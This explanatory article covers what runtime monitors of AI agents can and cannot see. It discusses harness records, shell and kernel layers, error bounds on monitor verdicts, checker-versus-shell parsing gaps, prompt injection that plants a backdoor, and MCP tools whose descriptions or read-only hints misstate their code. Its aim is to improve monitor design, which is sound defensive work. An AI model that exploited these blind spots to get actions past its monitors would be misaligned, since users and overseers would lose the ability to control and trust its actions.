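# The semantic gap between what an AI agent does and what its runtime monitor sees

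## What does a runtime monitor see when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents edit code, send email, query databases and change settings on live systems. Some of these actions can do damage, some of it permanent, so the people who deploy agents often add a runtime monitor, which judges actions while the agent is running and can allow, block or log them, or escalate them to a person. A monitor that can block actions is usually called a "guardrail".

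A runtime monitor usually judges a record of an agent's action, such as a line of text, a structured message, a screenshot or a summary, rather than the action itself. The *monitor's view* is all the information it receives about an action and its context. The action's *effects* are the changes it causes in the world, such as a file written, a process started, data sent or a database entry altered. Some policies are about effects, such as "never delete work that has no backup", and others are about the purpose behind them. The view may not contain enough information to determine either the effects or the purpose. The *semantic gap* is the difference between the information in the view and the information needed to apply the policy. Security researchers already used the term for the same problem in virtual machine introspection, which is inspecting a running virtual machine from outside it.

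### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The paper writes this loop out as an algorithm. The software around the model, called the harness, builds a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its memory and descriptions of the available tools, adds the user's message, and sends everything to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the longer list back. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

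A *tool call* is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how tool calls work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness gives the model a list of tool definitions, including one named "shell" that takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model replies with an object in JSON, a text format for structured data, that contains the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. The harness runs the command and records the output under the same identifier. An action written out as text or structured data is a *serialized action*, and monitors usually take serialized actions as input.

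Some tools come from external servers instead of the harness. These servers offer their tools to the model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to an industry consortium, the Agentic AI Foundation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name and a schema for its inputs, and the harness sends calls to the server. In Codex these tools appear in the same list as the built-in ones, but Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

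### One action from request to disk

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and history. The model lists the files, finds a folder of old build output and a few stray logs, and calls the shell tool with the command `rm -r build *.log`. This deletes the `build` folder and every file in the working directory whose name ends in `.log`.

The harness extracts the call from the model's output and starts a shell, the program that interprets command lines. The shell replaces `*.log` with the names of whatever matching files exist at that moment, say "debug.log" and "server.log", and launches the deletion program with those names as arguments. The deletion program can't access the disk directly, so it makes system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These calls open the folder, list its entries and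 remove them one at a time. If "build" holds forty files, the seventeen-character command leads to at least forty removal calls. The file system then drops the entries and makes the space available for other data. A monitor could record the action at any of these stages.

| Layer | What a record made there contains | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | The proposed command and the model's stated reasons, next to the user's request | Facts about files the model has not looked at; whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
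| Tool call in the harness | Tool name, arguments, working directory, session | Which files match `*.log`; what "build" holds |
| Shell | The expanded command: "build", "debug.log", "server.log" | The files inside "build"; the reason for deleting them |
| System calls | Each path opened or removed, the process responsible and its parent process | The user's request, the tool call and the session |
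| Disk afterwards | Which files remain | What removed the others, and why; what they held, unless a copy survives |

Real systems show the same pattern. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists what a monitor can inspect at each position, using one file read as its example. A monitor at a gateway, which relays traffic between the harness and its tool servers, gets the request's content and headers. A monitor inside the harness gets the tool name, the arguments and the session context. A policy check inside the agent's process, at the point where the program dispatches a function, gets the file's path as a bare value, without the tool name or session. A monitor in the kernel records that a process with a given parent opened that path, but it also records events from unrelated programs on the same machine, which someone then has to filter out.

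Even a fairly detailed record at the harness can leave out the information that matters. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) defines a tool call as five items: the tool's name, its arguments, the context, a budget and metadata. Its sample record describes an agent overwriting a configuration file in a repository. The record gives the path, the mode ("overwrite"), the root folder and the current version of the repository, but only a short reference to where the new contents are stored. From that record alone, a monitor can tell that the file will change but not what the new contents will be.

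*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses seven fields: the type of action, the tool, a plain-language description, the parameters, the raw text of the command or query, a session identifier and a timestamp. All seven describe the request. Yang explicitly assumes that side effects are observable as structured actions, but before execution the harness can observe the call and not its side effect, which hasn't happened yet.

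### The two directions of the gap

A monitor that records an agent's requests does not capture their effects, and one that records the effects still does not capture the purpose behind them.

In the tidying example, the tool call records the request and conveys the intention fairly well, especially if the conversation comes with it, but it doesn't list the files that will be deleted. The system calls record the effect and name every file, but they don't show that a developer asked for a clean-up.

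*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives another everyday example of events that don't show an agent's purpose. A developer asks an agent to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. At the operating system level, this becomes a series of file openings (the system call `openat2`) and program launches (`execve`), first for a compiler and then for Python to run the tests. None of these events contains a reference to authentication or a bug. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) describes the same gap between how people describe an action when they plan it and the system calls and resource accesses that reach the operating system.

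Zheng and colleagues also describe a case in which both kinds of record fail. An agent asked to refactor code looks up documentation, reads a web page containing hidden instructions, and inserts a backdoor. An application-level monitor records a successful "execute script" call, and an operating-system monitor records a shell process writing to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that the task changed halfway through.

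The attack in that story is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in the model's input and the model follows it as an instruction. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's prompt, from indirect injection, where it is in a web page, document, email or tool output that the agent reads while working. Prompt injection works because models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in other content, as the Model Context Protocol's maintainers explain on its blog (2026).

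The monitor also doesn't see where information came from, which matters because of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues point out that a flat log may show that the agent fetched a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. Similarly, the tool call to delete "build" from the repository would be identical if the idea came from a line that a stranger planted in the project's documentation.

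The missing purpose looks like the harder of the two gaps to repair. A program can look up which files are in "build", but deciding whether forty deletions are a reasonable reading of "tidy up" requires a judgement about what somebody meant.

### How monitors reach a verdict

The simplest monitors apply fixed rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them, in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may be other Bobs, such as a new colleague. The rule therefore triggers on any transfer and, if the recipient is not a family member, pauses until the user confirms. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action instead, or make the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec applies its rules before an action, after the action's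 result comes back, and when the agent finishes its task.

Anyone can read such a rule and predict what it will do, which is an advantage. But how well the rule works depends on its condition. A request to pay "Bob" doesn't establish who counts as family, so somebody has to supply that information. For agents that run code, AgentSpec offers a condition for destructive commands, with `rm` as the example, and suggests detecting file removal with a function that searches the tool's input for the relevant command. A text search like that would flag the clean-up of "build" and the deletion of the developer's only copy of a thesis in the same way.

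Trained classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, replace the handwritten conditions with a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) observes that guards of this type, which grew out of chat moderation, treat safety as "a property of text in isolation". Yang similarly objects that Llama Guard's verdict on a deletion command will depend on the surrounding text and not on the deletion being irreversible. Both works promote their own alternatives, so their criticism may be biased, but the description fits what these classifiers take as input.

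A monitor can also be a general language model that receives the record and a policy, reasons about them and gives a verdict. Unlike a keyword search, it can compare the command with the user's request. In the tidying example, it might well guess that "build" holds only generated files, since programmers usually use the name that way. That would be a good guess, but the model could check it only if the record included a listing of the folder.

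The monitor can also be a person who approves the agent's actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found approval during the run in 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins. The designs differ in what the person approves, such as a single step or a whole plan, and in how much they show about the action at the moment of decision. The Model Context Protocol's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the software show the tool's inputs before making the call. These inputs still only show the person what the agent is requesting. The protocol's maintainers describe a more informative dialog on their blog. When a user asks for a clean-up of old files, the software lists what it will delete before it deletes anything.

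Human approvers also have limits. Pirch and colleagues note that the parts of a session a user can read depend on the channel and the verbosity setting. A fleet of agents also produces more requests than people can meaningfully review, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), and the steps before a request may already contain a violation.

Many systems combine these methods in layers. *ElephantBroker* (2026) runs its least expensive checks first. Static rules catch the obvious cases, a language model handles those that remain ambiguous, and actions in certain domains wait for human sign-off even if the earlier layers have passed them. This order saves money and time, but it does not in itself give any layer more information. If they all receive the same command string, none of them has the list of files.

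### Before, during or after

Timing also determines what a monitor can observe. Before execution, it can still prevent harm, but it can only predict the action's effects. During execution, it can follow data and changes of state as they occur and stop the action partway, but an agent deleting forty files may already have deleted twenty. After execution, it can inspect the full effects, find the cause and help with the repair.

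A monitor that checks actions before they happen can take the agent's earlier steps into account. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a runtime monitor mathematically as something with an internal state that answers "allowed" or "denied" to each of the agent's requests and each attempt to read untrusted content. The state changes as the agent proceeds, so the monitor could, for instance, withdraw a tool once the agent has read something untrusted. In this definition, the monitor learns about the agent only from its requests and from labels attached to its steps, so anything those leave out cannot affect the verdict. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) raises a separate objection, that existing guardrails, including AgentSpec, give no guarantee about an action's effects once an external system has executed it.

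### The two error rates

A monitor can fail by letting a dangerous action through or by stopping a harmless one. Researchers measure each as a share:

- **False negative rate:** dangerous actions allowed, divided by all dangerous actions.
- **False positive rate:** harmless actions blocked, divided by all harmless actions.

The two error rates have different denominators, dangerous actions for false negatives and harmless actions for false positives. This matters because dangerous actions are normally rare. In an invented case of 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, a monitor with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2% would catch 9 of the dangerous actions and block about 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly two out of three blocks would be mistakes, even though the monitor's error rates look respectable.

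Monitors often have more verdicts than "allow" and "block". Sigdel and Baral use allow, deny, require approval, and transform, which changes the call before running it. Yang uses allow, warn, block, and review, and an action that gets a warning still runs. If a study counts a warning on a dangerous action as a catch, its false negative rate will understate how often dangerous actions ran.

Calculating both rates also requires knowing which actions were dangerous. Sigdel and Baral knew because they planted the unsafe calls themselves, and they report the share of those calls blocked (one minus the false negative rate) and the share of harmless calls denied. In real sessions, a person or a model has to label the actions afterwards. If the labeller works from the same command strings as the monitor, the two can agree perfectly and both be wrong about what happened to the files.

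## How can the same command be harmless in one case and destructive in another?

Programmers use Git to save snapshots of their projects, called commits. The command `git reset --hard` returns the project's files to the most recent commit. Suppose two coding agents run this command in different repositories, and their monitors receive the same command text. In the first repository, the developer has already committed everything, so the command changes nothing. In the second, the developer has worked for three hours on a new feature without committing it, and the command erases that work.

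According to the manual page *git-reset(1)*, the command discards any changes to tracked files (the ones Git already follows) and deletes untracked files that are in the way of writing tracked ones. How much data this destroys, if any, depends on what the folder contains at the time.

### Effects, states and views

Let *S* be the state of everything that an action *a* touches or depends on, such as files, accounts, settings and running programs. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects that *a* has when it runs in *S*. This notation comes from Zhang and Zhang's *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026). The monitor receives only its view, *v*, and not *S* or Eff(*S*, *a*).

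In the Git example, *a* is the same in both repositories, but *S* differs. Eff(*S*, *a*) is empty in the first and contains the loss of three hours' work in the second. A policy of "never destroy uncommitted work" requires the monitor to allow the first reset and block the second. But if *v* is just the command, a monitor that decides from *v* has to treat both resets the same way, so it will be wrong about one.

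A monitor can apply a policy without error only if situations that look the same to it always deserve the same verdict. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) calls such a policy "obs-observable", where obs is the function that turns events into what the monitor can observe. The definition covers whole histories as well as single actions. If two histories look the same through obs, either both comply with the policy or neither does.

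The paper also lists policies that fail this test in its own model. A policy against leaking passwords fails because the monitor records the size of a network transmission but not its bytes, so an upload that leaks a password can look exactly like one that doesn't. A policy against malicious intent also fails, because a well-meaning AI model and a hostile one can produce identical records.

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real guard that checks shell commands before they run. The guard receives the command, the locations of the agent's workspace and the user's home folder, and some read-only information about files, which it uses to work out where paths really lead. It does not receive the user's request, the conversation or the agent's reasoning, and it judges each command in isolation. These inputs are enough to distinguish reading a system file from writing to it,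 which the guard scores differently, but they would not reveal three hours of uncommitted work.

### The lowest possible error

How badly must a monitor do when its view leaves something out? Take a single view *v*. Some share of all actions produce this view and are harmful, which we can write as P(*v*, harmful). Another share produce the same view and are harmless, P(*v*, harmless). If the monitor allows everything with this view, it errs on the first share. If it blocks everything, it errs on the second. The best it can do is accept the smaller of the two, and adding these up over all views gives the lowest possible error:

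**lowest error = Σ<sub>v</sub> min( P(v, harmful), P(v, harmless) )**

Statisticians call this quantity the Bayes error. It is zero only when no view mixes harmful and harmless actions.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95 out of 100 hard resets happen in a clean repository and do no harm, while the other 5 destroy unsaved work. The monitor receives only the command, so it has the same view *v* in every case, with P(*v*, harmful) = 0.05 and P(*v*, harmless) = 0.95. The lowest possible error is 0.05, which the monitor achieves by always allowing the command.

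| Monitor's rule | Harmful resets allowed (of 5) | Harmless resets blocked (of 95) | Wrong verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Always block | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Block at random, half the time | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average | 50 on average |
| Allow only if the repository is clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This monitor never catches a harmful reset, so its false negative rate is 100% even though its error is only 5%. Blocking every reset gives a false negative rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 100%, and blocking half of them at random makes both rates 50%. The two rates add up to 100% whatever share of resets the monitor blocks, because its view carries no information about the harm.

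Something similar happened in a test of NEXUS, a monitor that looks for unsafe structure in an agent's plan. *NEXUS* (2026) tested the monitor on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks that often pairs a harmful task with a benign one that uses the same tools. The monitor received the list of tools but not the text of the request. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks, and 50.8% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false negative rate of about 30% and a false positive rate of about 68%, which add up to 98%. A set of fixed rules got the same overall score as the full system. The paper treats this as expected because the monitor was not meant to infer a harmful purpose from the prompt.

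Counting errors equally also makes little sense when one kind is much worse. Suppose 5 of every 100 resets are destructive, recovering from each one takes the developer 100 minutes, and dealing with a needless block takes 1 minute. Always allowing resets then wastes 500 minutes per 100 resets, and always blocking them wastes 95, so blocking is the better rule despite being wrong 95 times. At this rate, the two rules break even when a destructive reset wastes 19 times as much time as a needless block.

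The monitor can separate these cases if it also receives one bit of state, which records whether the repository contains work that the reset would destroy. The bit is "yes" for all 5 harmful resets and "no" for all 95 harmless ones, so the lowest possible error falls to zero. With the figures above, the bit saves 95 minutes per 100 resets compared with the best rule that lacks it, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about 57 seconds. Git can run it in far less. The check must cover untracked files as well as tracked ones, because a reset can also delete untracked files.

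Even the folder's state may not be enough to tell whether a reset is harmful. Suppose that in 2 of the 5 destructive cases the developer had asked the agent to throw the changes away, so only 3 resets are harmful. A monitor that sees only the command does best by allowing every reset, which gives 3 errors in 100. With the extra bit, the "yes" view contains 3 harmful resets and 2 harmless ones, so blocking all 5 gives 2 errors in 100. The total falls by only one error, but the monitor now catches all the harmful resets instead of none. To remove the last 2 errors, the monitor would need the developer's request, which it can't get by inspecting the folder.

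A person who sees only `git reset --hard` in an approval dialog faces the same 95-to-5 split. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it is also consistent with people approving commands whose effects they can't determine.

### What a more capable model can add

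The bound applies to every way of deciding from *v*, so a better model can get closer to it but can't go below it.

Monitors often do much worse than the bound allows, so a more capable model can help. If the conversation shows an agent editing three files and never committing them, a capable model can infer that a hard reset would destroy those edits, while a keyword filter can't. The conversation is then part of *v*, and the formula already accounts for everything that could be inferred from it. A model can also improve on the original bound by fetching more information before it decides, such as the state of the repository, because this gives it a new and larger view.

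*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a version of this result for the trade-off between missed violations and false blocks. For any tolerated rate of missed violations, there is a minimum rate of false blocks that no rule or combination of monitors using the same information can beat. More detailed information can lower this minimum but never raises it. The theorem assumes that blocking an action doesn't change what the agent does next, but real agents do react. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only without it, but 5 succeeded only with it.

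Ray also used 123 pairs of tool calls to test separately whether a judge has the information it needs and whether it can use it. Both calls in a pair had the same action and the same instruction behind it, byte for byte, but one instruction came from the user and the other from untrusted tool output. Ray measured how often a judge gave the unauthorized call the higher risk score, counting ties as half. A judge that receives only the action must score 50%, because its input is identical for both calls. When the judges also received the source of the instruction, a model with 0.5 billion parameters still scored 50%, while models with 3 billion and 7 billion scored 56% and 97%. The experiment tested only whether models use one labelled fact, so it doesn't measure their accuracy in ordinary sessions.

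Even reading an agent's internal activations does not help when the agent itself lacks the fact that determines whether an action is authorized. For *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of simulated tasks that differ in a single fact of this kind, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. They then tried to predict violations from the model's activations and from its text. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-violation, so 0.5 is guessing. Before the fact appeared in the session, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.51. Once the agent had the fact and had finished reasoning about its next action, predictions from its activations reached 0.94. A monitor that needs to identify violations earlier has to look up the fact itself.

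The same limit appears when software cuts information out of a monitor's view. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested 24 models as monitors on synthetic tool calls. Most were "decision models", which return probabilities instead of text. When Beno shortened very long actions to their first 16 kibibytes, the share of hazards caught fell from 100% to 65.2% for each of ten models. The test used only 20 actions, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the models' individual weaknesses don't easily explain ten identical results, and Beno concludes that preserving the missing input matters more than switching among these models.

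With the input intact, seven of Beno's models caught more than 98% of hazards from the tool call alone. This is consistent with some calls being undecidable on their own, because the score covers only hazards that a reader can identify from the call. Each call had a label for each of the policy's rules, and a label could be "unknown" if the call did not contain enough evidence. Beno left out those labels and some others, together about 1.5% of the total. How often real calls are undecidable can't be measured with a synthetic dataset.

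### When effects exceed the request

A monitor doesn't need to predict an action's exact effects if it can set a reliable outer limit on them. Zhang and Zhang build their theory on this idea. They define Req(*a*) as the set of effects that the monitor has verified as requested, and require that

**Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)**

The set of effects that the monitor checked must include everything the action does. This *soundness condition* allows the set to include effects that never happen.

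Zhang and Zhang study agents that change after a user has authorized them, for example by gaining new tools or memories. In their scheme, the user sets a ceiling, the largest set of effects the agent may ever have. At any moment, the agent has some active authority within that ceiling, and the monitor admits an action only if Req(*a*) fits inside the active authority. If the soundness condition holds, an admitted action's actual effects are inside Req(*a*), and so inside the active authority and the ceiling. No change to the agent can then take it past what the user allowed, provided that every protected effect goes through the monitor, the agent can't tamper with the monitor, and any helpers it creates stay within the same limits.

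The hard part is working out Req(*a*). For a hard reset, "return the files to the last commit" is a natural description, but it's unsound in a repository with uncommitted work because it omits the loss of that work. To be sound without knowing the state, Req(*a*) has to include the loss of any uncommitted work in the folder. If the policy forbids that, the monitor must block all 100 resets, including the 95 harmless ones. Soundness ensures that the monitor's errors are harmless commands it blocks, rather than destructive ones it allows, but doesn't reduce the number of errors.

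An unobserved change of state can break the condition even when the monitor makes no mistake. In Zhang and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent edit code and run tests while none of its tools can reach the network. Later, the harness reloads its configuration without notifying the monitor and gains a network service that receives the test runner's output. When the agent runs the tests, the request looks the same as before, and Req(*a*) still contains only running tests locally, but Eff(*S*, *a*) now also contains sending data over the network.

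The monitor applied its rule correctly, but to an outdated description of the system. Every further test run sends more data, with no limit on the total. Zhang and Zhang use the example to prove that their other conditions can't make up for an outdated description. The example is constructed, and they haven't measured how often real products fail this way.

The monitor can avoid this with an incomplete description of the state, as long as the description is cautious enough never to omit an effect the agent could cause. This caution leads to more false alarms. The guarantee also covers each effect only separately, not in combination. For example, reading a secret file and sending a message may each be permitted, even when doing one after the other leaks the secret.

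### Dependence on state

The effects of many commands besides hard resets depend on the environment. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, takes ordinary tasks and makes them hazardous by changing the environment. In one, the agent has to download a code repository, but the default destination folder already exists and contains a file the user wants to keep. In another, it has to restore a deleted poster from the trash, but the desktop already has an older poster with the same name. A careless agent would overwrite the existing file. Neither request contains a warning, and on most computers both tasks would be safe.

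State can also determine who receives data. Programmers usually send their commits to a server identified in Git by a short name, most often "origin". A setting in the repository determines whether `git push origin` publishes code to the company's own server or to a stranger's. Beno counts this among the facts that a monitor may need from outside the tool call.

Fetching the state helps, but the state can change before the command runs. If the developer saves a file after the monitor finds the repository clean but before the reset runs, the reset still destroys that work. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Liu and colleagues leave it to other defences, which they say CARE does not replace.

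### Commands that run other files

Some commands contain almost no description of what they do. JavaScript programmers type `npm test` many times a day, and it runs whatever command is listed under "test" in the project's `package.json` file. In one project, that may be forty quick checks of a date formatter. In another, it may be a script that empties a database and fills it with sample records before testing. That's normal if the database is a disposable copy, but if somebody has left the address of the live database in a settings file, the script erases the live data.

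The text of the command is the same every time. To learn its effects, a monitor would have to trace it through `package.json`, the script and then the settings file. The agent may have edited any of these minutes earlier, in a step that looked like routine programming. A monitor that judges commands one at a time would not connect that edit with the test run.

This makes a standing permission for such a command much broader than it looks. Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a classifier makes decisions that would otherwise go to the user. This mode drops the user's existing "always allow" rules for script interpreters and package managers' run commands, because those rules amount to permission to run arbitrary code.

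The monitor should often read the script, and for a ten-line script that will usually settle whether it is safe to run. But no method works for every program. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* gives a short proof, which uses a tool that simulates another program and performs a forbidden action only if that program stops. A method that could always determine whether such a tool is safe could also always determine whether a program stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. An analysis can still reject every program it can't clear, but then it will reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends results of this kind from the answers that programs compute to their observable behaviour, including the operations they carry out along the way.

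Unlike the error bound, this obstacle doesn't depend on the monitor lacking information. The monitor could have the whole script and every input and still have no sure way of working out the result. In practice, missing information is probably the more common problem. Few test scripts are mathematically hard to analyze, but many depend on a settings file that the monitor never received.

### Two readings of the same text

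Even a monitor that has the full command and all the relevant state can be wrong if it interprets the command differently from the software that runs it.

Li (2026) examines this problem in *ParseGap*. A typical checker in a coding agent uses its own parser to work out the command's structure and split it into parts, then compares the parts with a list of rules. If the rules permit the command, the harness passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. The two parsers can interpret the same text differently, so the shell may run something the checker did not approve. In Zhang and Zhang's terms, Req(*a*) comes from the checker's parse and Eff(*S*, *a*) from the shell's, so the soundness condition can fail even when the state has not changed.

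Li identifies three boundaries at which approval and execution can come apart:

- **Parsing.** The checker and the shell disagree about where one command ends and the next begins, or about how the text divides into words.
- **Utility arguments.** They agree on the words, but the harm comes from what the program does with them, or from settings and redirections attached to the command. Each program defines its own arguments: `-r` tells `rm` to delete folders with everything in them, and tells `sort` to reverse the order of lines. A checker that recognizes only the program's name may approve a "read-only" tool that can also write files.
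- **Confinement.** The approval itself changes the restrictions under which the command runs, so that it has an effect which the user's chosen sandbox would have prevented. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits what a program can reach.

The first two boundaries concern the meaning of the text. At the third, the checker may have understood the command well enough, but its verdict also changed *S*.

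To find such cases, Li ran each command twice, once through the product's unmodified checker and once through a real shell in an isolated container instrumented to record the programs launched and the files changed. Li counted a violation only if the checker allowed the command and the recorded effects broke the policy. Across eight widely used coding agents, every checker approved some commands whose effects violated the policy. Most of the test commands were deliberately adversarial, so the results don't measure how often the checker and the shell interpret a command differently in everyday work. Li also built a gate called ShellPlan, which executes the interpretation it has checked so that the command isn't interpreted a second time.

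Other software has had the same problem for years. In a command injection attack, a website treats a visitor's input as plain data, but a later program treats it as instructions. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) describe the general pattern in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, where a check works correctly but doesn't establish enough to guarantee what the receiving system needs. In the SolarWinds attack, for instance, customers' systems verified a valid signature on a software update, which confirmed who had signed the update but not that the company had built it from the intended source code.

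Kim and colleagues analysed 75 publicly reported incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which attackers got through despite a check. In 59 of them, the check did not establish what the accepted item would do, and in 40 it did not establish whether an earlier assurance was still valid. Because they selected only such incidents, these figures don't measure how often checks fail. But the incidents show that the gap between what a check verifies and what the accepted item means was causing damage well before language models were given shell access.

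## What do tool descriptions and screen clicks leave out?

Tool calls and graphical interface actions are both common, but they leave less in the record than a shell command, which names the program it runs and often the files it uses. When an agent calls a tool on an outside server, the record includes the tool's name and arguments but not the code the server runs. When an agent operates a graphical interface, the record may contain only a pair of screen coordinates.

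### When the description and the code disagree

Servers that use the Model Context Protocol usually provide a plain-language description of each tool along with its name and input schema. The model uses this information to choose tools, and a monitor in the harness normally has no better information about what a tool does. The protocol has no built-in way to check that the description matches the code.

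*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool whose description says it looks up the weather. The code does this, but it also saves the city in a local history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have added these steps to help the user, perhaps by personalizing later results, but neither the model nor a monitor could learn of them from the description.

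Their definition of *description-code inconsistency* covers what a tool is for and what it changes. Let Φ<sub>claim</sub> be the functionality that the description conveys and Φ<sub>act</sub> the functionality in the code. Let Ψ<sub>claim</sub> be the effects that the description discloses and Ψ<sub>act</sub> the effects that the code has. A tool is inconsistent if

**Φ<sub>claim</sub> ≠ Φ<sub>act</sub>, or Ψ<sub>act</sub> ⊈ Ψ<sub>claim</sub>**

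A tool's functionality has to match its description exactly, while its effects only have to be among those the description discloses. The second condition is Zhang and Zhang's soundness condition applied to a tool's description. If the code has an effect that the description doesn't disclose, a monitor that infers an action's possible effects from the description will miss it.

Shi and colleagues divide inconsistency into seven subtypes, which they illustrate with variations on a tool for searching files:

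| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
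| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Also opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the search term |

The first four are mismatches of functionality, and the last three are undeclared side effects.

### How DCIChecker works

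Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a detector that reads a tool's code without running it. For each tool, it assembles a "code bundle" containing the function that handles the call, the project's own helper functions within three levels of calls, and a list of sensitive operations, such as network requests, with their arguments where DCIChecker can work them out. The helpers matter because uploads and permission changes often happen there rather than in the function that handles the call.

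A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the bundle with the description. When asked whether the two are consistent, the model tends to say yes unless the mismatch is blatant, but when asked whether they are inconsistent, it finds fault too easily. DCIChecker therefore uses both prompts and accepts the answer if they produce the same label, including the same subtype. If the labels differ, it uses a third prompt to weigh the two lines of reasoning and decide.

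To test this, the researchers labelled 400 real tools by hand:

| Method | Share of inconsistent tools found | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt only | 47.21% | 95.88% |
| Reverse prompt only | 100% | 78.80% |
| Both, with arbitration | 97.46% | 96.00% |

The 97% is probably too high for ordinary use. DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 tools in the sample, but only about one in nine in the full collection. Of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample, 5 were inconsistent. If the same 2.5% holds for all 15,123 unflagged tools, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools and correctly flagged about 1,830, so it found roughly 83% of the inconsistent tools. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five errors, but the correction is clearly downward.

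### How common the mismatch is

Shi and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. It flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.20% after excluding the 2,170 tools that had no description. Inconsistent tools appeared in 35% of the servers, but 183 servers with three or more such tools accounted for 60% of the cases.

About three quarters of the cases are mismatches of functionality, and the largest subtype is overclaiming, at 35.4%. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8%, which is about 470 tools, or just under 3% of those with a description. (Each tool counts once, under its main subtype, so some of the others have undeclared effects too.)

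Overclaiming can cause harm when the missing feature is a safeguard, even though the tool does less than its description says. According to its description, one tool for placing orders on a financial exchange shows a confirmation prompt that requires the user's explicit approval, but its code submits the order immediately. A monitor that relied on the description could allow the call because the user would supposedly still have to approve the order.

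In plainer cases, a tool for echoing a message back also returns a secret key from the server's environment, and a converter for "local" PDF files uploads them to an outside service. Ordinary code scanners help little because they look for insecure code, not code that departs from its description. Semgrep, a widely used scanner, flagged 5 of the 197 inconsistent tools in the hand-labelled sample.

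Much of this is probably due to neglect. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, or describe a feature they never build. The protocol's Python toolkit can also use a function's internal comment as the tool's description, even though the programmer may not have written that comment for a model to read. Shi and colleagues write that many cases arise without an attacker, but they don't measure the share, and it is seldom possible to tell from source code what its author intended. A registry that checks descriptions before publication would probably fix most careless ones, but a dishonest author can run the same check and adjust the tool until it passes.

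DCIChecker also needs the source code, which a monitor often can't get. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that 9,234 of the 18,688 servers in a July 2026 snapshot of the protocol's official registry offered a remote connection. A client that connects remotely receives descriptions and results but no code, and the operator can change the code without changing the description.

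### Approval based on a tool's own label

The protocol also lets a server attach *annotations* to a tool, which software can use more easily than a paragraph of text. Four of them are yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside parties. Any hint the server leaves out defaults to the riskier answer.

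Nothing ensures that a tool's hints are true. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out that a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The specification leaves each client to decide how to do so.

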